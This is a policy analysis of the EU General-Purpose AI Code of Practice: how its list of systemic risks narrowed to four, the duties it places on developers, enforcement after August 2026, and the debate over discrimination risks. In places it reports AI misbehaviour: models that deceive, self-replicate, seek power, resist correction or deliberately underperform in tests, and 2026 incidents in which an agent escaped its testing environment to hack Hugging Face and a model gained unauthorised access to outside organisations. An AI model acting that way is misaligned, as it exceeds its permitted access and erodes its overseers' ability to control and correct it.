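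### Six types in the first draft

When work on the Code began in October 2024, the drafters had to take "international approaches" into account under Article 56(1) of the AI Act. They cited this instruction in the opening statement of the European Commission's first draft. The Act contains no similar instruction about academic taxonomies.

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Five of these have a counterpart among the risks that Recital 110 attributes to international approaches, and some reuse the recital's wording. The draft described discrimination as affecting "individuals, communities, or societies", as the recital does. It described manipulation as a threat to "democratic values and human rights", the phrase the recital uses for the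 danger from disinformation. The entry on weapons listed "development, design, acquisition, and use", which closely followed the recital.

Automated AI research was the exception. The drafters worried that models could greatly speed up AI development and so produce new models with unpredictable effects. The closest item in the recital, a model "training other models", is much narrower. Shevlane and colleagues come closer, because the AI development capability they describe includes helping people build dangerous systems faster.

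The drafters moved other parts of the recital to the remaining two sections of their taxonomy, which cover the nature and sources of risks. They listed chain reactions as one of several ways a risk can unfold, and self-replication as a source of risk under "dangerous model capabilities".

The influence of the 2023 research is clearest in that part of the draft. The heading is the researchers' term. Eight of their nine capabilities have an obvious counterpart in the first draft, and "situational awareness" and "long-horizon planning" appear under exactly those names. The ninth, political strategy, is doubtful because the drafters used only the general word "strategising". The drafters also separated a model's capabilities from its propensities, as Shevlane and colleagues had done. They listed power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems among the propensities, and the researchers had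 recommended testing for both.

Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead the drafting of the Code, though not in the working group on risk assessment. The drafters did not cite the paper, and by late 2024 many people in the field used this vocabulary, so the match may have come through a later document. It is still the best evidence of research influence in the EU's taxonomy. But Shevlane and colleagues wrote an original proposal for what developers should test, rather than merging other people's lists.

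### From six to four

In December 2024, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed five "selected" risks. The drafters had folded automated AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". Companies that signed would "commit to treating" the five as systemic risks, but only "commit to considering" a further set that included privacy, surveillance and infrastructure failures. The legal review MediaLaws objected in its *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* that the practical meaning of this distinction was unclear.

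For a while it was uncertain whether the list would stay in the Code. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for companies that never sign the Code. It added that parts of the taxonomy might therefore belong in its own guidelines.

In the European Commission's third draft, of March 2025, the drafters removed discrimination from the selected risks, leaving four, and turned the second list into "other types of risks for potential consideration". The final version, in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, lists the same four as "specified systemic risks". Most of the items the drafters dropped are still in the appendix.

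| Item | Draft 1, November 2024 | Draft 2, December 2024 | Draft 3, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list, under its old name | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list, together with disinformation | Main list, if large-scale and harmful | Main list | Main list |
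| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of human oversight; also a source of risk | Part of loss of control; also a source of risk | Source of risk; loss of control still covers models that create or improve AI autonomously |
| Discrimination | Main list, if illegal | Main list, if illegal | Optional list | Example to draw on; discriminatory bias is a source of risk |
| Disinformation and misinformation | Part of manipulation | Not named | Optional list, as "false content" | Example to draw on, as "false content"; producing misinformation is a source of risk |
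| Privacy | Risk that companies "may" identify | Risk to consider | Optional list | Example to draw on |
| Control of physical systems | Not named | Risk to consider | Source of risk | Source of risk |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Risk to consider | Optional list | Examples to draw on |

While the list got shorter, its wording moved closer to the texts of 2023. The first draft's entry on weapons did not mention barriers to entry. The drafters added "lowering the barriers of entry" in December, corrected it to "barriers to entry" in March, and applied the phrase to cyberattacks as well in the final text. They also added "operational use", a phrase from the White House's cyber item and Recital 110, in the third draft and kept it. Somebody seems to have gone back to the recital while revising the Code, or to have asked the drafters to do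 so.

The first draft followed the recital in treating manipulation as mostly about elections, trust in the media and disinformation. By the third draft, in March, it had become a model's ability to change what a person does, especially over a long conversation, by causing them "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices in almost exactly the same words, and the drafters referred to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. A 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues has a very similar phrase, about models that can convince people to do things they "would not otherwise do". Because Article 5 is a closer source, this resemblance is not good evidence that the drafters borrowed from the paper.

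### The reasons the drafters gave

In the first draft, the drafters had asked participants which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. In the second, they published the ones that they had used. Some came from the Act's definition and others from the nature of a risk, such as how fast it develops or whether anyone can reverse it. The remaining three were practical:

- **Coverage:** major international frameworks and guidance recognise the risk sufficiently.
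- **Assessability:** the developer of a model can assess the risk, or could reasonably be expected to find a way.
- **Established practice:** developers, scientists or others have shown that at least some aspects of the risk can be tested.

The drafters gave four examples of frameworks that count towards coverage: the G7's code of conduct, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, the interim report of a UN advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper on future AI risks and benefits. They did not name the AI Risk Repository, which had opened four months earlier, or the taxonomy of Uuk and colleagues, which was then four weeks old. They introduced the examples with "such as", so they may have consulted other documents.

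However, coverage can't have decided which risks made the main list, because the G7's code also includes privacy, disinformation and control of physical systems, and none of these made the list as a risk of its own. The other two practical criteria did more to separate the risks. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a pathogen much more easily than whether it will weaken privacy across a continent, which depends mostly on what other people do with the model. Shevlane and colleagues had excluded "structural risks" from their proposal for much the same reason.

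The drafters gave two reasons for cutting the list to four risks. They wanted to focus on risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the models, as the Act's definition requires. They also thought other rules dealt better with some of the removed risks, and named the Act's chapters on AI systems and the EU's laws on data protection, digital services and digital markets. Discrimination was the only risk removed from the main list at that point, so both reasons must apply to it. Its removal led to a dispute about fundamental rights.

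The Act can fairly be read to exclude discrimination, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and discrimination does not require an advanced model. In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs called this specificity "the core component" of the definition. But the drafters had included discrimination in November and December under the same definition. They then received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and there were workshops for the companies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes "considerable tension" in the negotiations over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme risks or give other kinds equal weight. The legal argument seems to have prevailed only after this pressure.

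The drafters explained the demotion of automated AI research less directly. In the second draft, where it stopped being a separate risk, they wrote that they had "clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves". This is consistent with the demotion, since the ability to do AI research is a capability, and the harm comes from what people or models do with it. The drafters also renamed loss of control and then changed the name back, explaining only that participants found the original clearer.

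In the third draft, the drafters also dropped the three practical criteria, reasoning that these might change and could depend on a company's circumstances. In the final text, they base the four risks on the Act's definition and on the nature and sources of systemic risk, "taking into account international approaches pursuant to Article 56(1) and recital 110". They identified those approaches in the second draft but not in the final Code.

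### Diplomatic texts or academic syntheses

The main list comes mostly from texts that governments had already agreed on. For two of the four risks, CBRN and cyber offence, the final Code contains phrases copied from the White House by way of the G7 and Recital 110. Loss of control came from Bletchley through the recital, and the Code's phrase "misalignment with human intent" resembles their wording. Manipulation is only loosely related to the recital's item on disinformation, and its later wording draws more on the Act's own ban. The drafters also explicitly cited the G7's code in the second draft and the recital in the final text.

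No comparable evidence connects any of the four risks with a synthesized taxonomy. All four were in the first draft, which predates the paper by Uuk and colleagues, so the paper's taxonomy could have contributed only if the drafters saw it before publication. The Repository was already public, but it contained nothing on these risks that was not already in Recital 110. The diplomatic list influenced the synthesis by Uuk and colleagues, who drew search terms from Recital 110 and reprint it in full, with the same missing comma.

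The drafters acknowledged no research taxonomy as a source for the list of risks. This omission is more significant because they sometimes did credit sources. In the glossary of the third draft, they attributed their definition of a "fully open" model to an expert synthesis, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

The longer list of examples in the final text leaves more room for academic influence. Companies have to draw on these examples when they look for risks beyond the four. Nearly all of the 13 categories in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy have some counterpart in the appendix, but the AI Act already covers most of them. Democracy, discrimination, fundamental rights, economic security and false information are all in Recital 110 or the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the first draft already mentioned the environment. That leaves non-human welfare, which the drafters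 added in the second draft and which has several possible sources, and concentration of power, which they added only in the final text. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy and the Repository both include concentration of power, but many other people were writing about it by 2025, and any participant could have suggested it.

Calling the main list's origins "diplomatic" is slightly misleading, because the idea that a model might copy itself did not come from diplomats. Research on dangerous capabilities probably shaped the White House list, and it very probably shaped the Code's list of risk sources. Those researchers, many of them at AI companies, were studying what a developer could find out by testing a model. The synthesizers instead collected harms that others had written about, which gave them a much longer list that includes many harms no test of a model would reveal. *AI, Digital Platforms,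 and the New Systemic Risk* calls the Code's four risks largely "traditional AI safety concerns". They are also, on the whole, the risks that a company can look for in its own model before release.

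## What the EU list requires of developers

A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter can't dismiss a risk on the EU's list as irrelevant to its model. It must also define measurable levels of that risk in advance and forecast when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached. The rest of the chapter applies to every systemic risk the company identifies, whether or not it is on the list.

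Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out these rules as numbered measures in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The list is in Appendix 1.4.

### The four specified risks

The drafters define the four risks as follows:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or by making an attack much more destructive.
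- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include a model that deceives people, copies itself, seeks power, resists changes to its goals, or builds and improves AI on its own.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
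- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters single out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

The definitions of cyber offence and harmful manipulation include limits of scale, while those of CBRN and loss of control do not. A model that helps a fraudster deceive one pensioner falls outside the definition of harmful manipulation, but a model that helps someone deceive a finance minister might meet it.

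### How a risk enters the assessment

Under Measure 2.1, the four specified risks count as systemic risks of every signatory's model automatically. For all other risks, the company works through a process:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model might create and that might be systemic. The list must be based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company also has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power.
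2. It analyses the characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and its possible sources.
3. It decides, from this analysis, which of the risks are systemic.

For the second step, Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential" characteristics, which are the three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also lists six contributing characteristics, such as whether the harm grows with the number of users, develops too fast for anyone to respond, or is hard to reverse. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk, including 14 capabilities, such as the ability to control physical systems, 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias, and 13 other factors, such as poor infrastructure security.

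Signatories must also consider outside information, and a synthesized taxonomy could have some effect here. The drafters suggest eight research methods, including literature reviews, and a database such as the AI Risk Repository would be an obvious place to start one. Signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office, a scientific panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The AI Office could presumably endorse a taxonomy project. Without that endorsement, a signatory is free to use other methods and not consult the Repository.

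A company can therefore consider a risk from the examples and then drop it, most easily by arguing that a much weaker model could cause the same harm. It must assess the specified risks, though it may well then conclude that its model poses very little danger of, say, a biological attack.

### From scenarios to a decision

Once a company has identified a systemic risk by either route, it takes the same steps:

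1. It writes scenarios of how the risk might materialise. The company decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be.
2. It gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, for example from incident databases, forecasts or interviews with experts.
3. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These might include adversarial testing or "human uplift studies", which compare what people can do with and without the model's help.
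4. It models the risk, which means working out the pathways that lead from the model to the harm.
5. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number, but a word such as "moderate" is also allowed.
6. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework and a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed.

At a minimum, companies have to complete this process before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests throughout development and monitor the model after release.

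Appendix 3 requires testers to try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time, which the drafters put at 20 business days or more for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too.

A company can skip the outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search, or if its model is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". An older model that hasn't gone through the Code's assessment can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out, the company knows enough about it, and there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference-model exemption is of little use for a new model clearly more capable than its predecessors.

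Measure 4.2 contains the strictest rule. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model, and they must add safeguards to reduce the risks and then repeat the assessment. CSET points out that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

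Each company defines "acceptable" risk for itself and has to justify that definition. The AI Office can read the company's full safety framework and a report on each model. Even so, two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the Code.

Competition puts particular pressure on this rule. Some safety frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer might accept more risk because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. The Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs to help companies apply the Code consistently, discussed these clauses in July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told the companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.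 It did not ban them, so a company could still argue that a rival's release makes its own model's added risk acceptable.

At the same meeting, the AI Office explained how companies can improve their risk assessments by studying how people use a model after its release. This will probably matter more for manipulation than for CBRN risks, because laboratory tests can show whether a model gives dangerous instructions but reveal much less about how it influences people over months of ordinary use.

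### Tiers and forecasts

The steps above are the same for all identified risks, with one exception in the last step. Under Measure 4.1, a company must normally judge each risk by setting measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, though it may add other measures, such as the model's propensities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for any other risk that tiers don't suit.

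Measure 1.1 also requires the company to describe, in its safety framework, the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on forecasts it produces with other developers.

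For cyber offence, a company might define one tier as finding known kinds of flaws in small programs, and the next as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. If its best model has reached only the first tier, the company needs to describe the safeguards for the second and forecast when one of its models will reach it. The AI Office then learns about the danger before any of the company's models poses it, and can compare the forecast with what happens.

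A company must forecast any risk for which it sets tiers, whether or not that risk is on the list. If it sets tiers for a fifth risk, such as large-scale privacy violations, it must forecast that risk as well. This gives companies a small incentive to judge tiers "not suitable" for anything outside the four listed risks.

### Manipulation and discrimination

The main list in the first draft included both harmful manipulation and large-scale discrimination, but only manipulation remains on it. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that political campaigns might use to talk to voters and employers might use to sort job applications.

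The developer must assess manipulation even if it is convinced that its model is no more persuasive than last year's. One scenario might be a campaign that uses the model to run thousands of fake accounts, each of which talks with an undecided voter for a week. To test this, the developer could have volunteers discuss a political question with the model, measure how far their opinions move, and compare the result with human campaigners' results. Matching a trained campaigner could be one tier, and doing twice as well could be the next. If the model has reached the first tier, the developer must say what safeguards the second would require and estimate when a model will exceed the first. These choices are all examples, because the drafters left the content of the tiers to the companies.

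The process gives developers an early way to set discrimination aside. A developer must draw on non-discrimination as an example when it lists possible risks, and then consider the risk's essential characteristics. If thousands of employers use the same model, one bias could affect millions of applicants, so the impact could be significant and could spread along the value chain. But an old, weak model can be just as biased, so the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. It would then not have to write scenarios, run evaluations for this risk or decide whether the risk is acceptable.

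The company would still have to explain itself, because under Measure 7.3 its report to the AI Office describes how it identified risks of the five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. The AI Office could disagree with the result. It might argue, for instance, that the new model can run an entire hiring process by itself, which older models couldn't do, and that the discrimination is therefore specific to advanced capabilities after all.

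If the developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, all six steps and the rule against proceeding apply. The developer could still avoid using tiers by showing that they don't suit the risk. A limit on the difference between the model's rejection rates for men and for women might be a better criterion, since bias is a propensity of a model rather than a capability that grows from one version to the next. In that case, the developer would not have to provide a forecast.

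The two categories overlap at one point, because the drafters' definition of manipulation includes "exploitation based on protected characteristics". A model that is unusually good at deceiving members of one ethnic group would therefore fall under the automatic route. An employer's biased screening tool wouldn't, because it doesn't distort anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

### Striking a risk from the Code

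The table applies the removal test to three entries in the final Code.

| Entry removed | What signatories could stop doing | What would remain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation, from the four specified risks | Assessing it in every case; setting tiers where these don't suit it; forecasting it if they set no tiers | "Democratic processes" as an example; the ability to manipulate as a possible source of risk; Article 55 | Changed commitment |
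| CBRN, from the four specified risks | The same in principle, but probably little in practice | "Public security" and "safety" as types of risk; CBRN capabilities as a possible source; Article 55 | Changed commitment, mostly on paper |
| Non-discrimination, from the examples | Considering it by name | "Fundamental rights" as a type of risk; discriminatory bias as a possible source; Article 55 | Almost no change |

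CBRN and manipulation have the same status in the Code, but being listed probably matters more for manipulation. A developer would almost certainly identify CBRN risk through the ordinary process, because it would be hard to argue that help with designing a pathogen has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. CBRN also suits risk tiers well. A developer could more plausibly argue that manipulation has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, since people have always spread propaganda and older models do it too, but its place on the list rules out that argument.

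An example such as non-discrimination adds little by itself. Signatories "will" draw on the examples, which is a commitment of sorts, but it only requires them to consider a risk that the broader category of fundamental rights already covers.

Including a risk on the list of four therefore changes what signatories are obliged to do, in the sense that a regulator checks whether they keep their commitments. The European Commission says that, for companies that adhere to the Code, its enforcement focuses on monitoring that adherence. If a signatory set no tiers for manipulation, the AI Office could treat that as a broken commitment.

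### What the list does not change in law

The list doesn't change the law, because Article 55's duty to assess systemic risks was already open-ended. Companies that sign the Code also accept tiers and forecasts, which Article 55 doesn't mention.

The law can also require more than the Code. The drafters state among their objectives that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory could properly assess all four specified risks and still breach Article 55 by overlooking a fifth. The Commission's description of the law doesn't exactly match the Code's list. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, from a Commission announcement, that advanced developers must address risks to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, the last of which is not among the Code's four.

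Companies can leave the Code at any time, and a company that never signs makes no commitment to set tiers. It must still report the measures it has taken and explain how they meet its legal duties. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

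The list thus has some influence on companies that refused it. A non-signatory that performs the suggested gap analysis will reach the four risks and have to explain what it does about manipulation instead of setting tiers. A good alternative should be enough, since the Act allows other routes to compliance and the gap analysis is only a suggestion. The list doesn't bind these companies, but it serves as a reference point in their discussions with the regulator.

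### Who signed and who refused

Many of the 21 signatories on the European Commission's list don't make frontier models, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter affects. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs write that they drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers.

That number may rise. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass this threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or use other criteria, and to state that the duties concern only risks specific to the most advanced models. If the Commission did neither, developers of fairly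 ordinary models would have to assess CBRN and loss-of-control risks, or show that the Act's presumption doesn't fit their model.

Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. It argued that the Code holds back innovation and that Europe is taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two major Chinese developers, aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either. All three have the same duties under Article 55 as the signatories for any model with systemic risk they place on the EU market.

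xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the safety chapter, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. On the four specified risks, its commitments are identical to those of Google or OpenAI, which signed everything.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) said that developers who refuse to sign give up the legal certainty that signatories enjoy. These benefits make the Code less voluntary in practice than it is in law, although Meta still did not sign.

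### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received them. According to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers of general-purpose models a document titled "Simple request for information". Companies whose models have systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

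Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. Some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and after that impose a fine.

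In October the names of two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, became public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen again named security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects, so these may be the requests that the AI Office sent in August.

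None of these subjects depends on the list of four risks. Article 55 already requires evaluation and adequate security, and the Code's rules on outside evaluators and monitoring apply to every identified risk. The incidents themselves are more closely related to the list, since a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is close to both loss of control and cyber offence. The requests may also include questions about particular risks that Virkkunen didn't mention. But the enforcement publicly known so far would have been possible without the list in Appendix 1.4.

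It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Code is clearer, since signatories commit to managing systemic risks throughout development, including before release, and to isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role.

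If the sceptical lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more than the law requires. The AI Office would have difficulty enforcing the Code's additional commitments, including tiers and forecasts, because it can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code alone. It could still ask about these commitments and treat a breach as a reason for closer scrutiny.

Staffing is a more practical limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. A tier is reliable only if the tests behind it are, and checking those tests for four risks at every major developer requires specialists in fields as different as virology and political persuasion. The AI Office has since appointed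 a lead scientific adviser to support this work and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also recommended.

### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change Article 55, but it affected two of the harms that the drafters had kept off the list of four. Discrimination in hiring falls mainly under the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems. Xinhua reports that the Omnibus postponed some of these rules until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Until these rules apply, a developer that decides discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model has fewer other duties under the Act, although older anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

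Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent are only examples in Appendix 1.1, with the same low status as non-discrimination. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate such material, effective 2 December 2026. The ban changes companies' legal duties because it binds them whether or not they have signed the Code, and it would still apply if the drafters deleted both examples from the Code.

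## The dispute over fundamental rights risks

The third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, put discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material on a list of risks that companies could choose whether to assess. By the end of the month, legislators who had negotiated the AI Act had protested to the European Commission. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, had also done so in an open letter titled *Civil society's urgent warning*.

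The argument for making these risks optional has three premises:

1. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. Discrimination and harm to privacy are not specific to those capabilities, because weaker models cause them too.
3. Other laws deal with these harms better.

### The drafters' case

If the first two premises are true, the conclusion follows whether or not any other law covers these harms. The wording of the Act supports the drafters. Article 3(65) first requires that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, then lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk might damage. Recital 110 names bias and privacy, but neither a recital nor the drafters of a voluntary code can remove a condition from an article. In the European Commission's third draft, the drafters wrote that the Act's provisions had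 "principally guided" them on what the Code should cover.

The condition also makes practical sense. Special duties for the 5 to 15 companies the chairs had in mind work well against dangers that only those companies can create, but poorly against bias, because an employer could switch to a smaller model that nobody had to assess and its rejected applicants would be no better off.

The drafters also had to keep the Code proportionate. Their third draft allows only measures that are suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for their purpose. Whether a model discriminates depends partly on what an employer or a bank asks it to do. *Civil society's urgent warning* reports the related argument that rights risks are clearer in finished products than in models. The letter also quotes the chairs' explainer, which gives a more pragmatic reason: they wanted to make compliance "as easy as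 possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already had.

Finally, companies had to assess and mitigate any systemic risk, even if it appeared only on the optional list. The drafters repeated in the third draft that a gap in the Code does not release companies from this duty.

### Whether reach is enough

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, published the most detailed reply a week after the draft came out. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the drafters set two conditions. A model must be advanced enough to fall under the rules, and each of its risks must come from what makes the model advanced. CDT thinks the first condition is enough, because such a model will be built into so many products that it amplifies even familiar harms.

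CDT finds support for this elsewhere in the Act. Under the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Companies must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. The Commission may also write its own rules to replace a technical standard that neglects fundamental rights, so it would be odd if the Commission had to accept a code with the same fault.

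Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, add the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 was trained with too little computation for the Act to presume systemic risk. The AI Office could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, partly because of how many people use it. If DeepSeek then signed the Code as drafted, it would not have to address the model's biases. Laura Caroli's view carries some weight because she worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

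This example shows that reach can bring a model under the rules, but not that every widespread harm from such a model is a systemic risk. The drafters are right about the grammar of the definition, because Article 3(65) mentions reach only as one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, and the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities.

The critics' better argument rests on Recital 110, which gives bias and threats to privacy as examples of systemic risk. If the definition excludes these risks, the legislators illustrated it with examples that don't meet it. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, published a letter in which legislators who negotiated the Act reject that reading. They call the draft "dangerous, undemocratic" and say that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks that providers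 must assess. The letter is good evidence of what some negotiators intended, but they wrote it a year after approving the Act, and a court would start with the text they approved.

Much of the dispute depends on the word "specific", which could mean that only the most advanced models create a risk, or that they make an existing risk much worse. The legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis also finds two possible readings of the definition, and Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises his concern that companies will exploit the ambiguity. People used weaker models for propaganda and hacking, so the strict reading would exclude manipulation and cyber offence, yet the drafters kept both on the compulsory list. On the looser reading, discrimination would qualify if more capable models discriminated more.

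### The evidence on dialect prejudice

CDT argued that they sometimes do. It cited a study of African American English and said that larger models can be more prejudiced against the dialect's speakers than smaller ones, even though they understand the dialect better.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the published version of that study. It adapts an old method from linguistics, in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 language models short texts, such as tweets, in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without ever mentioning race. In one version of the test, the paired texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect could explain a difference in the answers.

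The models described users of African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Hofmann and colleagues found these associations more negative than any recorded in surveys of American racial stereotypes going back to 1933. The same models gave much more positive answers when asked openly about African Americans. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder case they chose the death penalty more often if the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

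The study supports CDT's point about model size. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed the dialect better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements more positive but left the hidden associations in place. On the looser reading of "specific", the finding about size is evidence that discrimination belongs among the systemic risks.

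The study also gives the drafters some support. One of the models was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and was far from the frontier by the time they wrote the Code. If GPT-2 shows the prejudice, the prejudice is not unique to advanced models.

Later work supports both sides in the same way. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English tweets worse, and the gap grew when they saw both tweets in a pair together. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank candidates. But one of the three was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and none was among the most advanced models of 2026.

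The problem also appears outside the United States. Kondapally and colleagues cite research in which models judged speakers of some German dialects more harshly than speakers of standard German. They also reduced the bias for some traits by training a model to give the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the same score, although the improvement was inconsistent when the model compared the tweets side by side. Developers can therefore measure and partly correct this kind of discrimination before anyone builds a product on the model, which weakens the claim that it is mainly a problem of finished products.

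*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also traces part of the problem to the developer. It cites research showing that filters remove much of the African American English from training data, so that it appears in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The models that developers use to score answers during training also tend to give lower scores to the dialect. An employer that licenses the finished model controls neither the filtering nor the scoring.

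### What other laws leave uncovered

The drafters wrote that the optional risks were "better addressed" by the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in each.

| Law | What it offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Risk management and checks for biased data | Many products built on a model are not high-risk, and the maker of one that is need only deal with risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or technical information |
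| AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessments | An assessment of how a high-risk system affects people's rights | Only public authorities and some private organisations must do one |
| GDPR | Limits on the use of personal data, and impact assessments | Whether the law covers a particular model depends on a case-by-case assessment |
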